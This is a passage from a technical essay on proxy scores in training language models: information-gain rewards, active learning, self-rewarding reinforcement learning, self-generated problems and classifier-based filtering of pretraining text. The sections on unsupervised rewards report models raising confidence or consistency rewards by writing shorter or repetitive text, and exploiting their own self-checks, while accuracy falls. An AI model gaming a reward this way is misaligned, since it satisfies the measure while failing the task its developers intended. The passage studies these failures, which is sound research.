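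These results make it possible to estimate how many people a test of QUEST would need. Northcutt and colleagues treat 4.09 points as a quarter of a standard deviation, so individual gains have a standard deviation σ of about 16.4 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ between two groups at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs about

$$n = 15.7\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

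people in each group. If the six-point difference between the utility-trained and salience-trained generators were the same in people, about 117 per group would be enough. It would probably be smaller, because students would also read the chapter, and a whole hour of tutoring was worth only about 6 points in *StudentBench*. For a difference of 3 points the study would need about 470 people per group.

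Comparing two finished generators would take a much smaller study than the full human comparison that Lee and colleagues ruled out, and a study the size of *StudentBench* could easily do it. But if a typical question adds one point, measuring the utility of each question in people would take about 4,200 people per group, so a developer who wants to select thousands of training questions by their exam benefit still has to use a simulator or some other proxy.

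## When information gain helps a task and when it does not

Lee and colleagues' estimate of information gain was flawed, so their poor result doesn't show whether a sound measure would make a good training target. Other studies have rewarded models for reducing uncertainty in different ways. In some, the models finished guessing games much sooner, but in others they padded their answers with repeated text.

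### Two measures of what a question is worth

In 1956 the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed judging an experiment by how much it should reduce uncertainty about an unknown quantity. For a question x about an unknown θ, with answer y, the *expected information gain* is

$$\mathrm{EIG}(x) = H(\theta) - \mathbb{E}_{y}\left[H(\theta \mid y)\right] = I(\theta; y)$$

Here H is the entropy, which is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a certain outcome. The average weights each possible answer by how likely the questioner thinks it is. The result, I(θ; y), is the *mutual information* between the unknown and the answer. Lindley intended the measure for work whose aim is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world".

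A student in an exam does have to reach decisions. The *value of information* is the amount by which an answer should improve them:

$$\mathrm{VoI}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y}\left[\max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a,\theta) \mid y]\right] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a,\theta)]$$

Here a is the decision, such as which option to tick, and U is its utility. *Value of Information* (2026) applies this formula to AI agents that can ask their users questions. It also subtracts a penalty for asking, so the agent stops asking when no question's value exceeds its penalty.

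Suppose a student is unsure about two facts, each with two possible answers. The student has no idea about the first, which is not on the exam, and is 90% sure of the second, which is on the exam.

| Fact the student could learn | Belief beforehand | Information gain | Expected exam accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not on the exam | 50/50 | 1 bit | stays at 0.9 |
| On the exam | 90/10 | 0.47 bits | rises from 0.9 to 1.0 |

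A developer who selected questions by information gain would teach the student the useless fact.

Restricting the questions to examinable facts would not fully solve this. *Search as Computation Allocation* (2026) proves that ranking by information gain can be arbitrarily bad even when both facts affect the score. Suppose the exam gives 1 mark for the 50/50 fact and 50 marks for the 90/10 fact. Learning the first is worth half a mark on average and the second 5 marks, but the first has the higher information gain.

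Information about the right fact can also fail to help if it doesn't change the student's answer. Suppose a student is 90% sure of an answer. Three times out of four, a clue makes the student certain of it, and otherwise it lowers the student's confidence to 60%. The clue provides 0.23 bits of information on average, but the student gives the same answer either way, so expected accuracy stays at 0.9.

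Information gain and expected rise in exam score rank all questions alike if the student reports a probability for each possible answer and scores the logarithm of the probability given to the true one. An honest student's expected score is then minus the entropy of their beliefs, so the expected rise in score is exactly the information gain. José Bernardo proved in 1979 that a smooth scoring rule must be essentially this one if honest reporting maximises the expected score and the score depends only on the probability given to the true answer. *Expected Information as Expected Utility*, an essay that shares its title with Bernardo's paper, goes through the proof.

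For other kinds of exam, a developer can change the measure of uncertainty. *One if by Land, Two if by Sea* (2026) recounts that DeGroot generalised entropy to arbitrary loss functions. If uncertainty means the smallest expected loss a decision-maker can achieve, the value of information is also a reduction in uncertainty, measured in marks instead of bits.

Bernardo defended information gain by arguing that scientists seldom know how useful their results will be. *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents* (2026) makes a similar point about conversations where information may be worth having even though nobody has a particular decision to make. This is a good reason to use information gain when the outcome is unspecified, but it hardly applies to a developer who has already chosen an exam.

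### Guessing games

Information gain suits a guessing game because the player has to remove all the uncertainty to win. Suppose the answer is one of 16 equally likely animals. Asking "Is it a dog?" gains 0.34 bits on average, while asking a question that splits the animals eight and eight gains 1 bit. If the player had to guess immediately afterwards, both questions would be equally useful, since each raises the chance of a correct guess from 1 in 16 to 2 in 16. But if the player can ask three more yes/no questions before guessing, starting with the even split guarantees a win, while starting with the dog question gives a 56% chance. Information gain is therefore a better guide here than the value of information calculated only one step ahead.

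*GuessingGame* (Hutson, Vennemeyer and colleagues, 2025) had one language model try to identify an everyday object by questioning another. Each experiment covered 858 objects, with up to 50 turns per game. The researchers estimated the information gained from each answer in two ways. In the first, a third language model scored how strongly the answer supported concepts such as "metal", and the gain was the resulting shift in a probability distribution over concepts. In the second, they used ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts, to rule out objects that didn't fit the answer.

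Games were 43% shorter when gain on the concept measure was one standard deviation higher, and 19% shorter when gain on the ConceptNet measure was one standard deviation higher. The Spearman correlation between a game's average concept gain and its length was −0.63 for Llama 3.3 70B. It was stronger, at −0.95 and −0.90, in games played by two of the researchers and two volunteers.

The relationship between average information gain and game length is partly arithmetic. A player who narrows N candidates down to one needs log₂ N bits in total, so doubling the average gain halves the number of questions. The concept measure also gives any concept that has not come up before a prior probability of one in a trillion, so its first mention counts as an enormous shift in belief. New concepts probably run out as a game goes on, so a game's length would itself lower its average.

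Hutson and colleagues also used their measurements to improve the guessers' instructions. Information gain fell when the guesser asked several questions of the same type in a row, and forbidding this raised Llama's success rate from 39.4% to 80.0%. Open-ended questions brought more information than yes/no questions, and requiring them raised the rate to 97.4%. These improvements are large, but nobody selected or trained on the gain score itself, so they don't show how reliable the score would be under optimisation pressure.

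*Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues, 2025) selected questions for information gain, though only mildly. At each turn of a game about animals, the system listed 20 animals that fitted the answers so far and wrote five candidate questions. It predicted the answer to each question for each animal, then asked the question that divided the animals most evenly. Over ten turns, this led to better guesses than letting the model ask any question or choose among the five itself.

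They then applied the method to programming tasks with ambiguous instructions. The system wrote several programs and looked for a test input on which they disagreed. It then asked for the right output and discarded the programs that produced a different one. After four questions, more of its programs passed the hidden tests from two coding benchmarks, HumanEval and APPS, than when the model chose its own questions. The advantage was smaller for GPT-4o-mini than for the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo, so it may be smaller still for current models.

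In both studies, the score depends on the thing the player is uncertain about, such as which object, animal or program is the right one.

### Rewarding progress towards the correct answer

*Information Gain-based Policy Optimization* uses a related score in reinforcement learning. It trains search agents, which are language models that look things up over several turns before they answer. If the only reward is for a correct final answer, and all attempts at a question earn the same reward, the training algorithm learns nothing from them. The method therefore adds a reward for each intermediate turn. *A²TGPO* (2026), which builds on the method, describes this reward as the change in the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer a*:

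$$g_t = p(a^* \mid \text{turns } 1,\dots,t) - p(a^* \mid \text{turns } 1,\dots,t-1)$$

This is not information gain in Lindley's sense, because it uses the known correct answer and can be negative. Suppose a search moves the model from 50/50 to 95% confidence in a wrong answer. The entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.29, so a reward for certainty would go up, but here the agent loses 0.45. The rewards also add up to the total rise in the correct answer's probability, so an agent can't collect more simply by splitting its searches into more turns. (This holds for the raw rewards, and the normalisation in the training algorithm may weaken it.)

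The last turn still earns a reward for the final answer. *Information Gain-Based Policy Optimization* reports in its conference abstract that agents trained with this combination were more accurate than those trained with strong existing methods, and needed less data. The method only spreads the feedback over more turns and saves no labelling, because the developer has to know the correct answer to every training question.

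Later methods measure information gain differently. *CIGPO* (2026) computes the probabilities with a frozen copy of the model, so the measure stays fixed during training. *InfoPO* (2026) rewards an agent at each turn when a reply changes what the agent is likely to do next, without using the correct answer. A misleading reply can have this effect as well as a helpful one. *InfoPO* reports that high gains occurred mostly on steps relevant to the task, but it still combines the score with a reward for the outcome.

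When no single answer is correct, a developer can take the target from experts. In *Grounded in Reality*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) used 1,600 conversations between pharmacists and patients to train models to question patients. A question earned the full reward if it targeted something the pharmacist went on to find out, half if it was relevant but imprecise, and nothing otherwise. They left generic information out of the targets. Pharmacists often ask about pregnancy before recommending a medicine, so a model rewarded for asking might learn to ask almost everyone. The trained 7-billion-parameter model asked precisely targeted questions more than three times as often as before. Wei and colleagues also put a model trained this way into a live medical service and report that it had a higher task-success rate than human experts.

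### Information about the wrong thing

The two-unknowns problem arises in *active learning*, where a developer with a large pool of unlabelled examples chooses which ones to pay somebody to label. A common method, BALD, picks the example whose label should give the most information about the model's parameters, its adjustable numbers. Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues point out in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) that developers usually want accurate predictions and care little about the parameters.

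Information gain can be large even when almost none of it helps the task. In one example, a model is learning a curve, and the developer needs its values only between 0 and 1. The developer takes noisy measurements at 100, 200 and so on up to 10,000. These points are so far apart that each measurement covers a separate stretch of the curve and provides about half a bit of information. Together, the hundred measurements provide about 50 bits about the curve, but practically none about its values between 0 and 1. As the developer spaces the points further apart and takes more of them, the total grows without limit while the useful part shrinks to zero.

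They also tested this in a simulated classification task with 50 labels to spend. With a pool of 100,000 points, choosing by information about the parameters gave much lower accuracy than choosing at random. Accuracy fell as the pool grew, because a bigger pool contains more unusual points, which BALD tends to select. With the number of labels fixed, a bigger pool also makes selection stricter, so more optimisation pressure produced a worse outcome.

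Their remedy was to measure information about predictions instead. For a candidate x with label y, the *expected predictive information gain* is

$$\mathrm{EPIG}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x_*}\left[I(y; y_* \mid x, x_*)\right]$$

where x_* is a random input of the kind the model will face in use, and y_* is its label. In classification, maximising this is the same as minimising the expected prediction error under a logarithmic score, which is the case where Bernardo's result makes information gain and the value of information agree.

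The new score performed well on the pool of 100,000. It also matched or beat BALD on three standard datasets with two types of model. Its advantage was largest on images of handwritten digits when the task was only to tell 1s from 7s but the pool contained all ten digits. Bickford Smith and colleagues found that the score still worked well when they didn't know the target inputs and used the pool as a substitute, although a mostly irrelevant pool would presumably be a poor substitute. A question writer's equivalent of the score would measure how much an answer reduces a student's uncertainty about a randomly chosen exam question.

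### Rewarding a model for its own certainty

A model can also become more certain without learning anything. Some training methods reward a model for confidence in its own answers, or for agreement among them, so that the developer doesn't have to supply correct answers. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) compared five such rewards in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model, on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems, and tested it on three mathematics competitions: AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023.

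One of the rewards was majority voting, in which the model writes several solutions to a problem and earns a reward for each one that reaches the most common answer. At first this worked at least as well as training on the correct answers. Then test accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. When He and colleagues tuned the batch size, the sampling temperature, the KL penalty and the number of solutions per problem, even the most stable settings only delayed the collapse to about 1,000 training steps, roughly four passes through the data.

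The other rewards declined too, in different ways.

| Reward | What raises it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | Agreeing with the most common answer | Gradual decline |
| Self-certainty | Next-token predictions far from uniform | Gradual decline |
| Probability | A high product of the token probabilities | Answers became too short |
| Token-level entropy | Low average entropy of the next-token predictions | Repetitive text |
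| Trajectory-level entropy | High average log-probability of the chosen tokens | Repetitive text |

Answers get shorter because the token probabilities are multiplied together. If each token has a probability of 90%, the combined probability is 35% for ten tokens and 0.003% for a hundred, so the model can raise its reward by writing less. Averaging over tokens removes this incentive but creates an incentive to repeat text, because repeated text is easy to predict and raises the average.

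Majority voting avoids both problems but still reinforces the model's most common answer, whether or not it is right. With a KL penalty of strength β = 1, fully optimising for the vote would raise that answer's share from 40% to 64%, then 83%, then 93% over three rounds. Real training steps produce smaller increases.

He and colleagues used one of the entropy rewards to train the model separately on each of 25 problems. Its top answer changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong on only three of them. On the other 22, the model became more confident in its original answer. This explains both the early improvement and the later decline, since greater confidence helps on problems where the model's top answer is usually correct.

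How long the improvement lasted depended on the starting model. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40, while a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on another model's reasoning kept the accuracy of its rewards above 80% throughout. Across seven models, those whose improvement lasted longer also gained more from ordinary training on correct answers. A developer could therefore choose a starting model using short runs with this flawed reward, which took less than a fifth of the computation needed to test each model with full training.

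### Self-generated questions that stop teaching anything new

Some systems generate the problems as well. In R-Zero, one copy of a model writes problems and another solves them. The writer gets the highest reward when about half of the solver's attempts agree on an answer, on the theory that the solver learns most from problems at the edge of its ability. The solver then trains on the majority answer. However, an ambiguous problem could split the solver's attempts as a difficult one can, and nothing outside the two models corrects the majority answer when it is wrong.

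Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, ran this system for 15 rounds on Qwen3-4B-Base with the MATH dataset. After each round they fitted a small language model to that round's questions and answers, then measured how much worse it predicted the next round's text. They call this difference the *learnable information gain*. It reached zero at round 3, meaning the small model predicted the new text as well as the old.

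| Round | Accuracy, one attempt | At least one of eight attempts correct | Distinct correct solutions per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.6% | 73.8% | 2.70 |
| 4 | 43.0% | 75.4% | 2.64 |
| 8 | 38.3% | 68.6% | 2.09 |
| 15 | 28.9% | 55.6% | 1.41 |

Accuracy peaked one round after information gain reached zero, and by round 15 it was well below its round 2 level. The solver was also finding fewer different ways to solve each problem.

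In all six self-training methods that Wang and colleagues examined, information gain fell below a warning threshold one to four rounds before accuracy peaked. Stopping each method once the gain had stayed low for two rounds gave an average accuracy of 46.3%, compared with 39.0% without the rule. Choosing the best checkpoint with hindsight would have added less than one percentage point.

The gain is therefore useful for deciding when to stop, but a high gain doesn't mean the material is worth learning. The score measures unpredictability, so random characters would score very high. Giving more weight to novel examples added about one point of accuracy on top of the stopping rule. But when Wang and colleagues chose additional training data from outside, selecting by novelty alone did worse, at every amount of data, than selecting by similarity to problems the solver got wrong.

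### The condition that separates the cases

Two requirements explain most of these results. For information gain to help a task, the uncertainty must be about what the outcome measures, and the reduction must come from outside evidence.

| Study and target | Uncertainty about what is scored? | Reduced by outside evidence? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hutson and colleagues: the hidden object | Yes | Yes | Shorter games |
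| Kobalczyk and colleagues: the right animal or program | Yes | Yes | Better guesses and programs |
| *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization*: the correct answer | Yes | Yes | Higher accuracy |
| Wei and colleagues: facts the pharmacist needed | Yes | Yes | Better-targeted questions |
| Bickford Smith and colleagues: model parameters | Only partly | Yes | Sometimes worse than random |
| Bickford Smith and colleagues: predictions | Yes | Yes | As good or better |
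| He and colleagues: the model's own answers | Yes | No | Rise, then collapse |
| Wang and colleagues: self-generated problems | Yes | No | Rise, then decline |

These requirements are not quite sufficient, because the calculation also depends on reasonable starting probabilities. When Kobalczyk and colleagues weighted the candidate animals by the model's own probabilities instead of treating them as equally likely, the selected questions were much less useful, although the target and the evidence were the same.

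A model can also improve without outside evidence. He et al. found that majority voting did not collapse within 600 steps when they trained on 128 problems or fewer. The model improved on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 even when they trained it on 32 problems chosen because the majority answer was almost always wrong. They attribute this to the small training set, which barely changes the model overall, and to the added confidence, which carries over to other problems where the model's first choice tends to be right. The second requirement therefore predicts the results of long training on large datasets better than it predicts early gains.

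The model may also be able to supply the evidence itself. In another experiment, He and colleagues trained models on an arithmetic puzzle, combining given numbers to reach a target. Each model checked its own solutions, which is much easier than finding them. The checks became less accurate around step 200, when the model seemed to be exploiting them, but their accuracy recovered and the share of correct solutions kept rising. Self-checking worked much better than a reward for low entropy. Checking the arithmetic can lead the model to reject an answer it was confident in, which a reward for confidence can't do.

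## Filtering pretraining text by a quality score

Developers also use proxy scores to choose text for *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict the next token in a collection of documents. Much of this text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that includes a lot of spam and broken text. The outcome they care about is how capable the finished model is, but they can't train a separate model to measure the contribution of each of several billion pages. Instead, they give every page a quality score and train on the pages that score highest.

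### How a classifier becomes a quality score

The developer first picks a *trusted collection*, such as Wikipedia or a set of books, and trains a small classifier to tell its documents from ordinary web pages. For each new page, the classifier estimates the probability that the page came from the trusted collection. The developer treats this probability as the page's quality score and filters the pool by it, usually keeping a fixed fraction of pages with the highest scores.

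The classifier has to be fast enough to process billions of pages. A common choice is fastText, which scores a page by its words and short phrases. The classifier is trained only to distinguish the trusted collection from ordinary web pages, so it can rely on differences that have nothing to do with how useful the text is for training. If documents in the trusted collection are shorter than most web pages, short pages will tend to get high scores.

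### Performance that rose and then fell

Gao (2021), in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, tested how far this kind of filtering can go. The trusted collection was OpenWebText2, which contains pages linked from popular Reddit posts. The classifier was fastText, and the filter copied the one OpenAI had used for GPT-3, its 2020 language model. That filter draws a random threshold τ for each page from a Pareto distribution and keeps the page if τ is greater than 1 − s, where s is the score. With the version of the distribution that starts at zero, the chance of keeping a page is

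$$P(\text{kept}) = (2-s)^{-\alpha}$$

The filter always keeps a document with a score of 1. It keeps a document with a score of 0 half the time at α = 1 and once in 256 times at α = 8. Gao used six settings from α = 1 to α = 8, which discarded between 41% and 93% of documents. OpenAI's filter had discarded about 98.7%.

Every training set contained 40 GB of text, so any difference between the models has to come from which text the filter kept. To fill a set, Gao needed roughly 70 GB of raw text at the mildest setting and 580 GB at the strictest, assuming that the kept pages were of average length. If Gao had filtered the same pool each time, the strictest setting would have left less than an eighth as much text as the mildest, and a shortage of data could have explained a worse model.

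Gao trained models with 1.3 billion parameters and tested them on 13 tasks. Several tasks showed no clear trend because the results were noisy or close to chance. On most of the others, performance rose as the filter got stricter and then fell, with the turning point differing between tasks. On almost every task, the strictest filter did not produce the best model. The error bars account for the limited number of test questions but not for variation between training runs, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any single turning point.

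Gao attributed the fall to regressional Goodhart, but selecting for random noise would normally slow the improvement, not reverse it. A follow-up test points to a more systematic error. Gao trained a second classifier to tell books from OpenWebText and used it to measure how book-like each training set was. If the quality score favoured good writing in general, stricter filtering should have raised the book-like share by removing spam, which does not resemble books. The share stayed about level until the filter was discarding around 60% of documents, then dropped sharply. The share of text resembling medical abstracts began to drop even earlier.

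These drops in book-like and medical text came before results fell on related tasks. Results on LAMBADA, where a model predicts the last word of a passage from a novel, fell only once the filter was discarding about 20 percentage points more text than when book-like text dropped. Results on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research, fell soon after the drop in medical text. The timing fits the idea that the filter was removing useful text because it didn't resemble OpenWebText2. It isn't conclusive, partly because the second classifier could only choose between books and OpenWebText, so some of the apparent loss of book-like text could be junk pages being replaced by pages that look like OpenWebText.

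### Better benchmark results, worse predictions of the trusted text

In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, an Apple study first released in 2025, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026) got a different result. They used several trusted collections to filter RedPajama-V2, a web collection of 32 trillion tokens. They trained models with 350 million parameters, with enough text that none had to be repeated, and tested them mainly on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions.

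Stricter filtering generally raised accuracy with four of the five trusted collections: OpenOrca (instructions and answers), the ARC-Easy questions themselves, a mixture of instructions and Reddit explanations, and KnowledgePile. With the fifth, OpenWebMath (mathematical web pages), accuracy dipped when the filter became too strict. The researchers' explanation is that the selected text was too specialised.

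The researchers also measured each model's *loss* on the trusted collection, meaning how badly it predicted that text. As the filter became stricter, the loss fell and then rose, except when ARC-Easy was the trusted collection. With OpenOrca and KnowledgePile, the strictest filters gave a higher loss than no filter. So the models got better at science questions while getting worse at predicting the text the filter was supposed to imitate.

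This follows from what the classifier estimates. Let p_T(x) be the probability of document x in the trusted collection and p_W(x) its probability on the web. Trained on equal numbers from each, an ideal classifier gives the score

$$s(x) = \frac{p_T(x)}{p_T(x)+p_W(x)} = \frac{r(x)}{1+r(x)}, \qquad r(x)=\frac{p_T(x)}{p_W(x)}$$

The score rises with the ratio r, so both rank pages in the same order. A page can have a high r because it is common in the trusted collection or because it is rare on the web. An invented example with three kinds of text shows the effect.

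| Kind of text | Share of trusted collection | Share of web | Ratio | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with clear answers | 10% | 0.1% | 100 | 0.99 |
| Explanatory prose | 60% | 6% | 10 | 0.91 |
| Everything else | 30% | 93.9% | 0.32 | 0.24 |

Explanatory prose is the most common text in the trusted collection, but questions with answers get the highest quality scores because they are so rare on the web. Keeping the top 6.1% of the web gives 98% prose and 2% questions, while keeping the top 0.1% gives only questions. As the filter gets stricter, the training text first gets closer to the trusted collection's mix and then moves away from it. To match that mix, a developer would have to replace 64% of the unfiltered web, 38% of the top 6.1% and 90% of the top 0.1%.

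For a model that has learned the filtered text perfectly, the loss on the trusted collection is

$$H(T) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(T\,\|\,F)$$

where T is the distribution of trusted text and F that of filtered text. The entropy H(T) doesn't depend on the filter, so a rising loss means that the two distributions are moving apart.

Nait Saada and colleagues checked this by sorting the documents in KnowledgePile by score. As the filter became stricter, the loss on the top tenth kept falling while the loss on the bottom tenth rose sharply. In effect, the filter also selected within the trusted collection, favouring the part least like the web. That part also seems the most useful for the benchmark. Fine-tuning a larger model on the top tenth of KnowledgePile improved its ARC-Easy results, but fine-tuning on the same amount of text from the whole collection did not.

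They also tried *importance sampling*, which draws web pages to match the trusted collection's mix. In the invented example, the target would be 10% questions, 60% prose and 30% everything else. With OpenOrca as the trusted collection, importance sampling gave a lower loss on OpenOrca than the classifier did, but worse benchmark results. With ARC-Easy as the trusted collection, it improved both the loss and the benchmark results.

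Nait Saada and colleagues argue that filtered web text can be better for training than the trusted text, even when trusted text is plentiful. Their experiment supports this only weakly, because its "trusted" text was itself filtered web text, so it compares a loose filter with a strict one. OpenOrca is too small to train on, so they used the top 20% of the web according to an OpenOrca classifier as the trusted text instead. A model trained on it reached 50.1% accuracy. They then trained a second classifier on that text, and a model trained on the top 1% of web pages according to this classifier reached 53.8%.

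*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) gives more direct evidence. It introduces a public test bed in which researchers filter the same pool of web text and train models in the same way. The main measure, the Core score, averages results on 22 tasks, with 0 for guessing and 100 for perfect answers. Replacing a third of the training text with Wikipedia, books and other respected sources raised the score when the web text was loosely filtered, but lowered it from 31.1 to 29.9 when the web text was filtered with the paper's best filter.

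### What the score measures

If the score doesn't measure closeness to the trusted collection, it might still measure quality in some other sense. Nait Saada and colleagues proposed a test in which one set of documents counts as cleaner than another if a model trained on the first predicts the second at least as well as a model trained on the second does. With perfect training, the model trained on the first set could never do better, because the best training data for a kind of text is that text itself. In practice it can, because some text is easier to learn from.

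They first applied the test to documents whose tokens they had shuffled at random. Models trained on sets with fewer shuffled documents mostly did better, even when tested on sets with more, as expected if shuffling lowers quality. Higher classifier scores did not bring the same steady improvement. Models trained on pages with middling scores did better than those trained on the bottom 30% or the top 5%, and predicted the top pages better than models trained on the top pages did. The researchers suggest that the middling pages may be more varied, and conclude that the score mostly reflects similarity in style or subject.

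This definition of quality is demanding. A collection of good textbooks might be excellent training text and still fail the test because it doesn't prepare a model to predict advertisements. The result is a good reason not to call the score "quality", but it doesn't show that the score is a bad proxy for benchmark performance.

Other checks suggest that these scores depend heavily on style and subject. The OpenOrca classifier favoured short documents because OpenOrca's documents are short. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the GPT-3 filter and compared its scores with other standards.

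- News articles from factually unreliable outlets scored about as well as those from reliable ones.
- Among 12,100 essays from an English exam, the score had a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners' marks. The essay question mattered far more, and essays about advertising scored much higher than essays about travelling in a group.
- Among books that had won Pulitzer Prizes, poetry and plays scored lower than non-fiction.
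- School newspapers from wealthier, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher, although each of these effects was modest.

Better agreement with human readers would not necessarily fix this, because human judgement of a single page is also a proxy. It was a poor one in a comparison by Li and colleagues, who had 16 AI students and professors judge whether about 500 documents belonged in a training set. One filter used a language model to assess whether each document was helpful. Given one document that most of the judges had accepted and one that most had rejected, this filter would score the accepted one higher about 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But the model trained on its selection had a Core score of only about 28.5. The best and worst fastText filters would both rank such a pair correctly about 73% of the time, and several fastText filters led to Core scores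 above 31. Li and colleagues suggest that people may choose text that isn't diverse enough.

### Why the two studies disagree

The studies by Gao and by Nait Saada and colleagues differ in several ways at once, and none of the work discussed here reran Gao's experiment changing one thing at a time. Some of the possible explanations have been partly tested.

The best-supported explanation is the choice of trusted collection. The Apple study used the same type of classifier, models and benchmark for each collection. Accuracy rose with most collections, but with OpenWebMath it rose and then dipped. Li and colleagues ran a similar comparison with 7-billion-parameter models, using fastText and keeping the top-scoring 10% each time.

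| Trusted collection | Core score |
|---|---|
| Instructions and Reddit explanations | 41.0 |
| Wikipedia, OpenWebText2 and books | 37.5 |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 |
| OpenWebText2 | 34.7 |

OpenWebText2, the collection that Gao used, came last. A model trained on a similar web collection without any classifier scored 36.9, so this filter may well have done harm, although the unfiltered collection was a different copy, prepared slightly differently. The winning collection combines OpenHermes 2.5, a set of synthetic instructions and answers, with popular answers from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) describes it as mostly instruction and question-and-answer text, not encyclopedic or book-style prose. Many benchmarks consist of questions and answers, so selecting for this style could help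 on them directly.

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (Mizrahi, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result with a different selection method. Average accuracy on ten benchmarks was 56.0% with no filter. Selecting text close to Wikipedia left it at 55.9%, and selecting text close to computer code from GitHub lowered it to 52.3%. Accuracy rose to 60.2% with the collection that won in DataComp-LM.

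The choice of tasks probably matters too. Gao's 13 tasks included predicting words in novels and answering medical questions, while most of the Apple results come from school science questions. A filter that removes fiction can lower scores on predicting words in novels without affecting scores on science questions. Nait Saada and colleagues also found that no single trusted collection was best on every benchmark.

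The type of classifier is a less likely explanation, because Gao's was, if anything, the better type. Gao used fastText, and the Apple study used a classifier based on *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent a document's meaning. In DataComp-LM's comparison of filters, the Core score was 30.2 with fastText, 27.2 with an embedding-based classifier, and 27.5 with neither.

The range of thresholds doesn't explain the difference either. Gao's strictest filter kept about 7% of documents, while the Apple study kept 1% in at least one experiment and still saw an improvement. Gao's random threshold also let in some low-scoring pages, which should have made selection weaker. These studies didn't test whether a random threshold changes the result in some other way.

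### How strict a filter should be

Model size could also matter, since Gao's models were almost four times as large as most of those in the Apple study, and larger models may get more out of varied text. Mizrahi and colleagues measured how the best threshold changes with the amount of computation. They ranked documents by closeness to the ten benchmarks and trained models on the top 3%, 10%, 30% or 100%. The best percentage to keep, F, grew with the number of arithmetic operations in training, C:

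$$F = 4\times10^{-5} \times C^{0.25}$$

This gives about 4% at 10²⁰ operations and 22% at 10²³. The best percentage grows slowly, by a factor of only 1.8 for each tenfold increase in computation. These figures apply when developers enlarge the model and its training data together. When Mizrahi and colleagues trained a model of fixed size on more and more text, the best threshold loosened much more gradually.

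Gao's runs used about 10²⁰ operations, assuming the usual sequence length of 2,048 tokens. At that scale the formula gives a stricter filter than any Gao tried, yet Gao's models were already getting worse. So model size seems a poor explanation for the decline, unless the best threshold depends heavily on the score. It may well, since the formula was derived using a score based on the benchmarks themselves.

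Evidence from other filters is mixed. In DataComp-LM, keeping the top 10% gave a Core score of 41.0, against 39.8 for the top 15% and 38.7 for the top 20%. This fits the formula, which gives about 11% for models of that size. But on the full set of 53 tasks, the top 15% did as well as the top 10%. Nait Saada and colleagues varied model size and training length with several trusted collections and found no clear trend in the best threshold after allowing for noise. They think Mizrahi and colleagues reached a different conclusion by relying on extrapolation. That is a fair criticism of the 30% figure, which applies to models beyond the fitted range, but the shift from 3% to 10% falls mostly within that range.

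All these experiments assume an unlimited supply of web text. When the supply is limited, a strict filter also forces the developer to repeat documents. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) studied this case by filtering a fixed pool of 670 million tokens in five ways. The strictest filter, DataComp-LM's, left 2.1% of the pool, or about 14 million tokens. They trained models of up to a billion parameters for as long as further training helped, and measured how well the models predicted three other text collections.

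Small models did better on most of the five filtered sets than on the unfiltered pool, but models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did best on the unfiltered pool. Even adding documents with shuffled words helped the larger models, perhaps because words such as "France" and "Paris" still appeared together. With larger pools, models had to train longer before the unfiltered text gave better results. A billion-parameter model needed about one pass through the 670-million-token pool but ten passes through a pool of 10 billion tokens. Extrapolating to 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues estimate that training without the filter would start to give better results at around 10³⁰ operations, about 2,000 times their figure for the largest existing training runs.

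This result doesn't contradict Gao's, because filtering made the training sets smaller as well as changing their content. It shows that extra text can help more than selected text when computation is plentiful, but it is little evidence of whether the score picked the right pages. Mizrahi and colleagues' formula would reach 100% much sooner, at about 4 × 10²⁵ operations, but their pool had already been through some cleaning and included rewritten text. They warn that the formula may not hold at such extremes.

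### Selecting text that resembles the benchmarks

Researchers usually judge a filter by the benchmark results of the models trained on its output. Mizrahi and colleagues made benchmark performance the explicit target by selecting text similar to the benchmarks instead of relying on a trusted collection.

1. They turned the benchmarks' training questions, along with a sample of 10 million web documents, into embeddings.
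2. Each question ranked the documents by similarity, and each document's score was the best rank that any question gave it.
3. A fastText classifier learned to recognise the top 10% of the sample, and they used it to score the whole pool.

Removing documents from this pool that overlapped with the main test questions made little difference. The method matched the accuracy of DataComp-LM's filter with about 55% of the computation. A language model with 302 million parameters, used as the classifier, identified the top documents correctly 82% of the time, compared with 75% for fastText, but training on the text it selected produced a slightly worse model.

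Selecting text for one benchmark could leave the model close to chance on another. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, the model scored 53.0% when the text was selected for MMLU but 26.2% when it was selected for LAMBADA. Guessing gives 25%. Selecting for all ten benchmarks together gave 48.9% on MMLU.

To see whether ten benchmarks were broad enough, the researchers tested larger training runs on 39 others.

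| How they selected the text | Average on the ten benchmarks | Average on 39 others |
|---|---|---|
| Close to the ten | 66.5% | 44.2% |
| Close to the 39 others | 65.0% | 46.4% |
| DataComp-LM's classifier | 64.8% | 46.3% |

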